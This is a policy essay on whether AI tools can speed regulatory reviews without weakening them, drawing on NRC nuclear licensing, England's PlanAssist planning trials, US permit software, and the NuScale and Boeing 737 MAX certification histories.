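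The assumed rates also account for much of the protocol's advantage over ordinary AI tools. Dave and colleagues estimate that a review would cost $64 million if each side used its own tools but kept the formal channel. They call the gap between that and the protocol's $28 million structural, meaning that it comes from the channel and not from what the AI can do. But for complex questions they assume that separate tools would remove only 40 per cent of the work outside the formal channel, because an agent without structured data from the other side can do less. On that assumption, the complex tier costs about $48.3 million with separate tools. If the protocol also removed only 40 per cent, the tier would cost about $41.5 million, so replacing the channel would save about $7 million there, rather than the $29 million in the moderate scenario.

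The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, compares the $28 million and 15 months with $500 million and seven years. But NuScale spent the $500 million on its whole application, while the $28 million covers only the questions and answers. The paper's own baseline is $89 million and 42 months, which gives a saving of 68 per cent in cost and 65 per cent in time.

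The 15 months come from a separate calculation, in which the 291 novel questions determine the schedule. Of these, 252 can proceed in parallel. Their physics calculations take 15 days, which a language model cannot shorten. Specialists then review the drafts at three a day, which takes 84 days, and routing takes another five. Together these steps take 104 days. The other 39 questions depend on earlier answers, in chains up to six deep. Each link takes 15 days of calculation, seven of human review and five of routing, so six links take 162 days. The total is 266 days, or about nine months, and the estimate adds six months for work before the application.

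With separate tools, routing takes 30 days per cycle instead of five, and the same calculation gives 21 months. The case against the formal channel is much stronger here than in the cost model, because the delay repeats at every link of a chain. Most of the remaining time comes from physics and human reading. If specialists read only one and a half novel drafts a day instead of three, the review would take nearly 18 months, the limit that a presidential order of May 2025 sets for decisions on new reactors. An agency running late could save weeks by having specialists read faster.

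### How much of the exchange is friction

Dave and colleagues, who proposed the protocol, collected 1,236 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors and had a language model classify them by subject, type and outcome. About 69 per cent were answers to RAIs, and 95 per cent had no "blocking issue". They base their case largely on these figures, which they call a massive opportunity to replace the human pipeline with agents.

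A blocking issue in this classification is something outside the exchange that holds it up, such as guidance the NRC has yet to issue or data a supplier has yet to send. It is unrelated to whether the document raised a safety concern. Suppose a reviewer asked why two emergency pumps shared a power supply, and the company answered by redesigning the supply. The exchange would have made the reactor safer but would still count among the 95 per cent, because nobody had to wait for an outsider. Most of the answers to RAIs in the collection led to a new analysis or a revised section of the application, so many of them changed something, even if only the text. Dave and colleagues do not report comparing the model's labels with a specialist's.

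In their own tiers, however, only 12 per cent of the questions are routine requests for facts, while 64 per cent are complex or novel. Routine and standard questions together account for $3.1 million of the $89 million cost. If friction means easy questions that somebody could answer from a database, agents could remove all of it and still leave more than 96 per cent of the cost.

Hard questions involve some friction too. The paper assumes that passing a question between the two organisations takes half the labour on a routine question, a quarter on a complex one and a fifth on a novel one. Over all 4,000 questions, that comes to a little under a quarter of the work, or about $22 million. This is probably the fairest estimate of friction that the paper supports. The projected saving of $61 million is almost three times as large, so most of it has to come from agents doing engineering analysis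 and writing, which is different from that work being unnecessary.

When a question that needs two hours of work takes 60 to 90 days to resolve, nearly all of that time is spent waiting, which doesn't help find faults. The NRC has also found ways to shorten the wait without agents on both sides. In an audit, its staff look directly at a company's calculations and working documents, then decide what the company must formally file. For simple facts, they can send a request for confirmatory information, which needs only a short reply.

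The harder disagreement is over what counts as friction. Dave and colleagues list the lack of a precise definition of a "credible event" as a source of delay, because NuScale and the NRC spent time debating which accidents the design had to withstand. They also mention that the company redesigned valves in the emergency cooling system during the review, so the staff had to review them again. A better definition would have saved time, but deciding which accidents a reactor must survive is a large part of what a safety review is for. The redesign counts as friction only if the original valves were good enough.

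The NRC could settle some of this from its own records. Nakanishi reports that staff preparing the agency's AI tool for power uprates are also asking which RAIs are still necessary. They could use past files to count how often each kind of question led an applicant to change the plant rather than the wording, then drop the kinds that never did. The count would miss faults that applicants fixed before filing. It would also miss what their engineers learned by writing the answers, which is Guerra and Khlaaf's main concern.

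### A licence chapter in a day

The 208-page chapter that Everstar's tool produced is a better example of friction than most RAIs. The Energy Department authorises experimental reactors through its own process, which requires a safety analysis. A company that later wants to sell the same design commercially needs an NRC licence, which requires much of the same information in a different format. Rewriting an analysis for a second agency is unlikely to reveal much about the reactor, so there is a good case for giving that job to a machine.

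The demonstration covered chapter 5 of an application for a generic gas-cooled reactor. According to Nuclear News, the tool worked from three safety documents written by specialists. Experts also wrote instructions for each step, which specified what each section needed and told the tool to cite sources for its statements and check its own work. The source documents were preliminary, so the chapter had gaps, and the tool flagged missing or inconsistent information. A human editor might easily have smoothed over some of those gaps.

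The one-day figure leaves out the time experts spent writing the instructions and checking the result, so the comparison with four to six weeks of human work is too generous to the tool. The Department of Energy reported that an expert had examined the chapter for accuracy, consistency and missing information, but it gave no count of errors. It plans to add a reviewing agent that will compare generated documents with NRC guidance, and a scoring system for the tool's output. The tool had difficulty telling safety limits from normal operating ranges, which suggests that the conversion was not wholly clerical, because a person who moves a number into a new format has to know what the number means.

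In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tested a different tool and published its mistakes. At the Idaho laboratory, they used Microsoft's permitting software, running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, to write an introductory chapter for a small gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts judged that the draft would cut the time to produce the document by about half. They also found that it described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that the reactor does not have, and one objected to a power level of 600 megawatts in a chapter about a microreactor.

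The most instructive error was in the leakage limit for the containment building, which the design documents set at 5,500 cubic centimetres a second and the tool wrote as 10,500. Under the protocol, asking for this limit would be a routine question worth two hours of work, yet the wrong answer would nearly double the leakage that the plant appeared to allow. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the correct limit from the same design information, so this sort of mistake is becoming rarer. Easy questions can still matter a great deal to safety, and an agency that stopped asking them would need another way to catch wrong numbers.

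The estimate of half the time is an expert judgement, since nobody timed two teams writing the same chapter. The Energy Department has also cited a recent study for a broader claim, that AI could cut both drafting time and the regulator's review cycles by as much as 50 per cent. Nearly the same words appear in the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), a white paper from a programme at the Idaho laboratory. That paper describes how the programme would evaluate a drafting tool, and it gives the 50 per cent as a potential saving. The later test covered the drafting of one chapter and did not include a regulator's review.

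### Time savings at the regulator

The NRC has been finishing reviews faster, and most of the evidence for this does not involve AI. Its December 2025 web page, *Licensing Efficiencies*, compares planned and actual times for six projects. The safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming took 18 months instead of 27. The review of Kairos's Hermes 2 test reactor project took 10 months instead of 14, partly because the agency reused environmental information from the company's earlier project. According to the page, staff were piloting AI on one enrichment plant application and using it to research precedents and compare documents, but the page does not attribute the shorter reviews to AI.

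These figures offer some support for the friction view. TerraPower's review took a third less time than planned but used only 11 per cent fewer resources than estimated. If the staff did nearly as much work in far fewer months, much of the time they saved would probably have been spent waiting. The Hermes 2 review used 43 per cent fewer resources than estimated, as one would expect when a second review can rely on work from the first. But the comparison depends on how accurate the original estimates were, and the agency has since begun to cut its estimates of time and effort by at least 15 per cent in advance.

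Others have drawn a similar conclusion about reform without AI. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), from a group that wants more nuclear power, credits the NRC with shortening reviews without changing their diligence or substance. Dave and colleagues cite an NRC report that process changes alone reduced staff hours for operating reactors by 35 per cent and schedules by 40 per cent. Basia Sall says AI is now saving months, but these earlier reductions make it difficult to say how much of that time would have been saved anyway.

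The agency is still deciding what it wants from the technology. Caroline Carusone, who replaced Flanders as its chief AI officer in June 2026, described the aims at a workshop in September. Carusone wants to hear in a year that inspectors spend less time on administration and that reviewers find information faster, and does not want to measure success by the number of new tools (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). Carusone added that this must not compromise the quality or independence of the agency's decisions. To check this, the agency would need to count the faults that its reviewers found before and after they began using the tools.

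## The view that machines can do the clerical work while officials decide

Most governments that buy these tools, and most companies that sell them, draw on both of the views above. They think much of the paperwork is friction, but that a person must make the decision. So software finds, sorts and summarises the material, and an official weighs it and decides.

England is trying this on a large scale. PlanAssist, a tool that Google DeepMind built with the UK government, helps council planning officers with householder applications, which are requests from people to extend or alter their own home. These make up 69 per cent of all planning applications, according to *Building better planning*, a page by the government's Incubator for AI. The government put the work out to tender in November 2025 and made bidders build a working prototype, which planners helped to judge. Google Cloud, DeepMind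 and the British AI company Faculty won the £8.2 million contract.

### From the form to a recommendation

Suppose a couple in north London want to add a kitchen at the back of their house. They send the council a form, drawings and photographs. Normally a planning officer checks that nothing is missing, looks up the rules for the site, reads the neighbours' comments, weighs it all and writes a report recommending approval or refusal. PlanAssist does a version of each of these jobs before the officer does.

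*PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (Blake, 2026) describes how the tool uses Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, to read the text, drawings and photographs in a single pass and compare them with the council's list of required documents. It then looks for constraints on the site, such as a protected tree. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), DeepMind's account of the prototype, adds that the tool picks out the relevant national and local policies, provisionally assesses whether the kitchen complies, and cites the passage behind each assessment. It also summarises the neighbours' objections and drafts the report, including the reasons and any conditions, such as a requirement that the new bricks match the old ones.

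The officer gets all this as a finished analysis. Maltby and Leow (2026), in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, write for Faculty that the officer can click on each step to see the information behind it. The tool also recommends accepting the application, accepting it with conditions or declining it. An image in GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form under a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". An officer using the tool can start from its recommendation and work back to the drawings, rather than working from the drawings towards an answer. That could matter a good deal if automation bias is strong.

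The officer can edit the reasoning or overrule the recommendation, and Larter and Thacker write that officers review every line the tool generates. In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team, counts sorting applications, finding policies and precedents, and flagging constraints as administrative work. It leaves balancing competing considerations, knowing the area and weighing the effect on people's homes to the officer. But a draft report with a recommendation already contains a provisional balance of those considerations, so the tool does some of the work the ministry assigns to the officer.

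PlanAssist will often read machine-written text. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026), a property lawyer's article for surveyors, reports that applicants use AI to draft planning statements and heritage assessments, and that residents use it to write objections.

### What the pilot measured

The trials began in May 2026 in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. All three councils had volunteered, and the ministry wanted a mix of planning environments. At the end of October, Larter and Thacker (2026) announced in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* that the tool had cut householder assessment times by up to 58 per cent. Blake describes this as a cut in the time officers spend on assessments. The 58 per cent figure is the top of a range, so the typical saving was presumably smaller.

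Officers' working time is a very small part of the time that applicants wait. Two earlier pilots of ordinary planning software, without PlanAssist, show roughly how long officers spend on an application. In Lambeth, the software cut the time for validating and assessing a householder application by 40 per cent, or 35 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025), so the whole job must have taken a little under an hour and a half before. MHCLG Digital's *Advancing digital planning* (2025) gives early figures for lawful development certificates in Barnet. These certificates confirm that a project needs no planning permission, and officers took just over half an hour to process one with the new software and an hour longer with the old system.

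If a case also took about an hour and a half to handle before PlanAssist, a 58 per cent cut would save about 50 minutes. A householder typically waits eight weeks, or about 300 working hours. The officer spends about half of one per cent of that time handling the case, and the rest goes on queues, neighbours' comments and messages back and forth. Faster handling can shorten the queue, because each officer gets through more cases, but the 58 per cent figure doesn't measure the change in the wait.

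The reported results also include little about quality. The ministry described the first phase of trials as a test of whether the prototype "genuinely delivers value for planning officers". Blake's report on the results gives no error rate, no count of how often officers overruled the tool, and no comparison with decisions made without it. Officers may finish sooner because they no longer have to search for old documents, or because they no longer read the new ones. To find out which, a council could give the same applications, some with deliberate faults, to officers with and without the tool, and count the faults each group found.

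The government has expanded the trials anyway. In June the ministry planned to add nine authorities if the prototype showed clear benefits, but Blake and GadgetBond report the figure as 12. A national rollout could follow from 2027.

### Eight weeks, four weeks and near-instant decisions

In the government's June press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, ministers promised that a qualified planning officer would review and approve every assessment before any decision. They also aimed to cut the average wait from eight weeks to four. The ministry's blog post sets a more ambitious long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions", but it promises only that a human officer "will always be involved" in the process. That phrase is as loose as "human in the loop" in the US Interior Department's order.

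Four weeks looks like just enough time for careful reading, since councils normally give neighbours 21 days to comment, which leaves about a week for everything else. Tools alone cannot make decisions near-instant, because that would also require shortening the comment period or no longer waiting for comments on routine cases.

Councils could afford to have officers read the draft for every householder application. England receives around 350,000 planning applications a year, about 245,000 of them from householders. If an officer spent 20 minutes on each draft and its drawings, the total would be roughly 82,000 hours a year, or the work of about 50 full-time officers across the country. But an officer who reaches a case two days after it arrives and reads for 20 minutes is quick, not near instant, and the closer a council gets to the long-term goal of near-instant decisions, the harder it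 becomes to fit in those 20 minutes.

Meanwhile, fewer people are taking part in these decisions. The government has changed the rules for planning committees, in which elected councillors vote on applications, so that officers can decide more small cases such as larger extensions and loft conversions. The rules took effect at the end of October and greatly limit the influence of councillors and residents, according to *Campaign Pack* (Quinn, 2026), a guide for Liberal Democrat councillors, who oppose the change. For many applications, the officer will be the only person at the council with a say.

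### Turning old records into data

Extract, the other tool in the government's announcement, is a better example of clerical work. It digitises records of conservation areas (districts that councils protect for their character), Article 4 directions (which remove the usual freedom to make certain changes without permission) and tree preservation orders. An officer uploads a scan, and the tool reads the text, including handwritten notes, and traces the boundary on the map. The officer then corrects the result and exports it.

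An officer can spend up to two hours creating one such record by hand. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that the tool takes two minutes for some types of record, a saving of 98 per cent. The Incubator for AI's *Extract Evaluation* analysed more than 400 records and estimated that the total time to create a record falls by about half. Most of the difference between the two estimates is probably time people spend checking and correcting the output, which needed only minor edits in around two thirds of cases and more in the rest.

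The developers could measure accuracy because each record has a right answer. MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025) describes the test set they built, which paired old documents with correct modern data. PlanAssist's recommendations are harder to score because two competent officers may disagree about whether an extension is too bulky for its street.

Mistakes in records can still affect decisions. If Extract draws the edge of a tree preservation order a few metres off and the officer misses the error, PlanAssist may later find no protected tree in the couple's garden. The officer who decides on their kitchen would then have no particular reason to doubt that result. People who trace boundaries by hand make this mistake too, but until now an officer who doubted a boundary would have gone back to the original map.

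### Checking plans before an official sees them

American cities divide the work on building permits in the same way, and the software often runs before a reviewer opens the file. The figures below come from Stateline, except those for eCheck, which come from *The Work Before the Work*, an essay by the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, a US group that studies permitting technology.

| Place | Tool | Result or target |
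|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | CivCheck compares house plans with local codes and guides applicants through corrections | 1.4 rounds of review instead of 3.4; 32.5 days instead of 73 |
| Seattle | CivCheck, in a pilot | Initial review takes about half as many days; 35% fewer rounds of correction |
| Several municipalities | eCheck, from the company Archistar, compares plans with local codes | 55% fewer review cycles; 81% fewer resubmissions |
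| Denver | An AI plan review platform, for about $4.6 million over five years | Target: accept 80% of applications in the first round, up from 37% |

In Honolulu, reviewers asked for an average of 7.7 corrections on applications that had been through CivCheck and 23.5 on the others. The difference is a sign of deterrence if applicants fixed those faults before filing. But applicants who used the tool may already have been better prepared, and the city was also replacing its whole permit system. Denver's target is also ambiguous, because a city can accept more applications in the first round by getting better ones or by requiring less of them.

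Bakersfield, California, now decides permit applications for rooftop solar panels, electrical panel upgrades, home car chargers and new roofs almost instantly. Lorinc reports in *AI is shaking up local permitting processes* that staff used to spend 30 minutes to an hour on each. Symbium, the company that makes the software, translates the rules into code, so the same input always gives the same result, whereas a language model predicts an answer. Officials in effect decide once, when they approve the coded rules, and nobody weighs the individual permit. That seems reasonable for a new roof. The English ministry also wants near-instant processing, but it promises to judge every application on its own merits.

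In US environmental review, the case for this division of labour depends on what causes delay. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center argues that the cause is usually sorting comments, checking citations, tracking document versions and describing the project, and rarely the environmental analysis. In its main example, a federal project drew 2,600 public comments. Four people would normally take four weeks to sort them, spending the first week proposing category names before anyone had properly read a comment. With an AI system, the job took about six hours. At Idaho National Laboratory, writing project descriptions was the slowest step in preparing categorical exclusions, which cover kinds of project that an agency has already found to need no detailed study. A developer there built a tool to draft the descriptions in about a week and a half.

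These are practitioners' accounts, and nobody has compared them with a log of how reviewers spend their days. They fit what happens in nuclear licensing, where a simple question can take two months to go through the formal channel. The essay also makes the stronger claim that none of these tasks requires professional judgement.

### Two premises

This view depends on two premises. The first is that clerical work can be separated from judgement, so that a machine can do it without deciding anything. The second is that officials will spend the time they save on judgement. If both are true, review becomes a stronger check at a lower cost, because officials spend more of their day on questions whose answers could stop a bad project.

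Ministers expect planning officers to spend the saved time on complex applications, such as new housing. Even if they do, simpler ones, such as loft conversions, will get less human attention than they used to.

### When a missing document is a matter of judgement

In Seattle, CivCheck was 87 per cent accurate on whether files were complete and 92 per cent accurate on whether designs complied with the rules. Completeness sounds like the most clerical question in a review, but if it were the easy part, one would expect CivCheck to have scored higher on it. The gap is small and may be chance.

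Loft conversions show why clerical work can be hard to separate from deciding. Bats often roost in English roofs and are protected by law, so a council will ask for a bat survey if a roof is likely to contain any. To accept a file without a survey as complete, someone has to judge from the age of the roof, gaps under the tiles and nearby trees that bats are unlikely. If the applicant ticks "not applicable" and the software accepts it, the applicant has made an ecological judgement that nobody at the council has reviewed.

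A file can also contain every required document and still omit a fact that matters to the decision. Suppose the couple's drawings show their own house accurately but leave out the neighbour's window that their kitchen would put in shadow. Software that compares the file with the list checks only that the site plan and elevations are there. An officer who is wondering about the neighbour's light finds the drawings incomplete.

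The same goes for project descriptions. An official who reads that a road agency will replace a drainage pipe may rightly conclude that no detailed study is necessary. If the description leaves out the temporary track that lorries will use across a wetland, the conclusion is still right for the project as described. The Center is correct that writing a description isn't making a determination, but the official's determination covers only what the description includes.

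Sorting comments loses information too. Suppose eighty people write to complain about lorries, and one of them, a farmer, mentions that the route crosses an old mine shaft. All eighty letters belong under "traffic", and a summary reporting widespread concern about traffic would be accurate, but an official who read only the summary would not learn about the shaft. A good model or a careful clerk might well pick it out, but either would have to judge that it matters.

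The first premise is true of some tasks and false of others with the same name. Software can confirm that a drawing has a scale bar without judging anything, but deciding that a file needs no bat survey requires a judgment about whether the project could affect bats.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders can fairly say that the official who decides never did all the clerical work personally. In many councils, support staff check that applications are complete before a planning officer sees them, and the officer relies on their work. A tool that cites its source for each step may be easier to check than a colleague's tick. Officials also made plenty of mistakes before these tools existed. Michael Lane of SPUR, a California planning group, told Lorinc that the permitting platforms are probably 80 to 90 per cent accurate and that human error had been a problem too. His figure is a rough guess.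 Accuracy of 87 per cent is bad news only if people do better, and cities seldom publish a figure for their own staff.

Another reply is that an official can correct the machine before the decision is final. This works well for errors an official can see, such as a wrong citation or a policy that doesn't apply. It works much less well for the missing survey and the farmer's letter, because an officer who reviewed every line of the draft, as Larter and Thacker describe, would not find them there.

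Some vendors accept that their software has limits. Ben Coorey, Archistar's founder, told Lorinc that software can check anything measurable and that subjective questions are still best left to planners. Cyrus Symoom, whose company owns CivCheck, calls the software a fact-checker and expects the planner to catch its mistakes. For questions with definite answers, a better form may be enough. The English ministry is consulting on a compulsory data standard that would tell applicants exactly what to provide and in what format, because officers lose time chasing details that are incomplete or hard to find (MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026)).

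To handle the harder cases, PlanAssist could show the officer a list of every document it treated as unnecessary, with the reason, and every letter containing a factual claim about the site that its summary left out. The officer could then look at the roof in the photographs and ask for the bat survey after all. Checking the list might take five or ten of the fifty minutes the tool saves.

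## What reviewers caught when people did all the writing and reading

Critics and defenders of machine review disagree about how much human reviewers used to catch. The well-documented reviews of a NuScale reactor and a Boeing airliner support opposite conclusions.

### What NuScale changed during its review

In December 2016 NuScale applied for a design certification, in which the NRC approves a reactor design in advance so that later buyers don't have to defend it again. The NRC staff finished their review in August 2020. Bergman (2021), NuScale's vice president for regulatory affairs, wrote in *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC* that the review took more than a quarter of a million hours and that the company made about two million pages available to the staff. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises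 the Commission independently of its staff, held about 40 meetings on the design.

The usual figure of 4,000 questions comes from Dave and colleagues. The NRC staff's own account, *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), has no total, and NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025) shows that someone later asked for one. The total depends partly on whether one counts questions, formal requests or answers. In the NRC index, the staff put eight questions about the regional climate into two formal requests, or RAIs, and NuScale answered one of the eight twice.

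The staff did not sort the questions by whether the answer changed the reactor, but they listed the most important design changes and wrote that NuScale made some "unilaterally to complete the design" and others in response to staff concerns. The emergency cooling valves and the boron in the cooling water show the difference.

NuScale's reactor is meant to cool itself without pumps after an accident. Valves at the top of the reactor vessel let steam out into the surrounding steel containment, where it condenses, and valves lower down let the water back in to the core. The system works if at least one of the three upper valves and one of the two lower ones open. ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020) lists failures of these valves among the most important contributors to the risk of an accident.

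Each valve has a block, a device that keeps it from opening by mistake. NuScale left the block out of the design it described to the staff in early meetings, and had no test results for the block when it applied. Its tests during the review led to what the NRC staff called numerous changes in the valve system. The company found these faults itself, but federal rules require an applicant to demonstrate that each safety feature works, and the committee and the staff both insisted on a test programme. NRC (2020) recorded that staff had watched sample runs at the Target Rock facility in New York. The modified valves passed, and even with the block jammed shut, a spring opened the main valve once the pressure had dropped.

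NuScale would probably have tested a new valve before selling a reactor that relied on it, so the review may deserve credit only for getting the tests done earlier and with outsiders present. The redesign was expensive, and Dave and colleagues count it as friction, but it made the reactor safer because the tests had shown that the original valves needed changing.

### The boron problem

The NRC's reviewers can claim much more credit for a change involving boron. Boron is dissolved in the reactor's water and absorbs neutrons, which helps keep the chain reaction shut down. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into water with very little boron. If enough of this water collected and then flowed into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

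In a supporting report, NuScale treated the requirement to show that the core would stay shut down as "not applicable" to long-term cooling, arguing that there was no credible way for a large volume of dilute water to reach the core. In a formal question, the NRC staff described a path in which steam would leave through the upper valves, condense in the containment and return through the lower valves. The report had an entry under every criterion and an explanation for the one it skipped, so finding this path required someone who could picture where the water would go.

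NuScale replaced its answer to a related RAI twice between September 2018 and November 2019, according to Rad's company letter, *ECCS Setpoint and Riser Design Change Impact on NuScale's Response*. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reports that the advisory committee (ACRS) raised the danger again in March 2020. NuScale proposed a fix, but committee member Jose March-Leuba objected in April that it relied on ten valves all working. On 1 June, the ACRS wrote that dilute water could cause a sudden rise in power and damage the core, and that it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until NuScale resolved the issue. The company changed the settings at which the valves open and added holes to the riser, the chimney above the core, so that water containing boron could mix with the dilute water outside it.

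NuScale had calculated the chance of core damage at 3 in 10 billion for each year a reactor module operates. The NRC's benchmark is 1 in 10,000, so the design appeared to beat it by a factor of more than 300,000. The committee replied in its letter that nobody could substantiate such a margin yet, partly because the calculation left out the boron scenarios. A risk figure like this covers only the accidents its analysts thought of, so someone who checked every sum might have found no mistake.

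The argument continued after the review. An internal evaluation, NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, held that the new holes and settings were inadequate and that operators could still cause catastrophic core damage while recovering from an accident. In a reply to the dissent, an NRC official agreed that the water outside the core would become more dilute over time but said that NuScale had analysed this over a 72-hour period, along with various disturbances, and that the staff had reviewed the work. The committee backed certification in July but asked, in ACRS's *Report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, to see the recovery strategy later. Nobody has built a plant to this design, so there is no operating record to show whether the dissenter was right.

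| Issue | Where the change or objection came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Piping | NuScale had not finished the design | NuScale did the calculations during the review |
| Cooling valves | NuScale's tests, which the rules required | Redesigned and retested |
| Boron dilution | NRC staff and the advisory committee | New valve settings and holes in the riser |
| Shielding where pipes pass through a wall | NRC staff; NuScale saw no safety benefit | Excluded from the certification |
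| Leakage from gas monitoring after a severe accident | NRC staff; NuScale disagreed | Excluded from the certification |

World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that NRC staff expected a future licence applicant to supply more information on the excluded items, so the review postponed those disputes.

Bergman complained mainly that the company too often gave in to the staff to keep the review moving, even when its own experts saw no safety benefit. Some of these concessions changed the design or the way operators would run the plant. Bergman had an obvious interest in a cheaper review for NuScale's next application, but the NRC staff agreed with him in part. They wrote that reviewers did not always know how much their subject mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, and so put more effort into some areas than the risk may have warranted.

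The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues" in the review. Even if each had drawn 20 questions, that would account for 580 of the 4,000, leaving about 85 per cent on other matters. Some of those surely improved the reactor. But the numbers fit a review in which most questions changed little and a few objections changed a great deal, so people who call the paperwork friction and people who call it safety work can both cite NuScale. An agency that wanted to automate most of the questions would need to know in advance which ones would matter as much as the boron question, which began with an item marked "not applicable".

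### An aircraft that no longer matched its file

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong at a point where NuScale's review had worked. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every document, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve documents on its behalf, a system called delegated certification. The FAA can keep any subject for its own engineers, and it is supposed to keep the new and risky ones. Boeing paid the roughly 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

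The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its handling in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing initially told the FAA that MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, worked at high speed, and needed signals of both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force.

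In early 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to correct this. The system could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before, and Boeing dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could set it off. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could act again a few seconds later, and two full activations would take the tail close to its limit. The safety assessment that Boeing had given the FAA's engineers still described the weaker version.

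The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a badly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS more than twenty times. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that Boeing's certification documents had never presented the MCAS software as one complete function. Separate groups had received different parts of the information, and the panel thought the FAA would probably have looked harder if its technical staff had known the details. In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the FAA documents detailing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test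 staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, focused more on what Boeing knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and the company judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some Boeing employees with delegated authority knew this, but the FAA did not. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an older function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. Deterrence went wrong here, because the prospect of a review led the company to change its description of the software and not the software itself. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether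 one faulty sensor could trigger the system.

Boeing and the FAA both said at first that they had followed the normal process. Boeing's engineers had judged the high-speed case more dangerous, so they saw no need for a new assessment when they strengthened MCAS at low speed. If the rules allowed this, the documents could be in order while the aircraft was unsafe. Sociologists call this gap between procedures and their purpose means-ends decoupling.

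### Who looked at the current design

NuScale and Boeing both changed a safety system after describing it to the regulator, and in both cases the company's own tests had prompted the change. NuScale's staff and the NRC's reviewers worked through the valve changes together, with new analyses and outsiders watching test runs. At the FAA, by contrast, the people who flew the aircraft knew that MCAS had become stronger, but the people responsible for certifying it had a document with the old number, and nobody outside Boeing compared that document with what the pilots knew.

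A machine reader could have failed in the same way. A model that compared Boeing's safety assessment with the regulations would have been reading about a version of MCAS that no longer existed. A model that could also read the flight-test records might have noticed within minutes that one document gave 0.6 degrees and the other 2.5. But however good the model was, the agency's rules would determine whether it received those records.

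Finding a fault is useful only if someone can insist on a change. The advisory committee could not refuse NuScale a certificate, but the Commission takes its advice seriously, and the company needed the certificate before anyone would build the reactor. The design also existed mostly on paper, so adding holes to the riser meant redoing analyses rather than rebuilding anything. Boeing had much more to lose, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. The employees best placed to object also worked for Boeing.

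The FAA always had the legal power to refuse, so a lack of power does not explain the failure. According to the House committee, FAA specialists did find another fault. They wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a bursting engine, but FAA managers sided with Boeing. The agency's engineers first examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, and had not finished when the second aircraft crashed. Before letting the MAX fly again in November 2020, the FAA required MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time the angle rises, and never move the tail further than pilots can counteract.

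### Evidence from many reviews

People remember the NuScale and Boeing reviews because something unusual happened in them, so those cases are a poor guide to how often review works. Studies of larger numbers of companies help, although most of them cover inspections rather than file review.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency had offered lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and corrected them. A commitment to do this is easy to make and hard to verify, like a statement in an application that the company has a quality programme. They asked under what conditions plants that made the commitment went on to improve their compliance.

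Regulatory surveillance accounted for much of the difference. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions, which suggests that companies take a promise more seriously when they have chosen to make it. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. This last result matters most for permits, because the applicants whose files most need checking give the least reliable assurances. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

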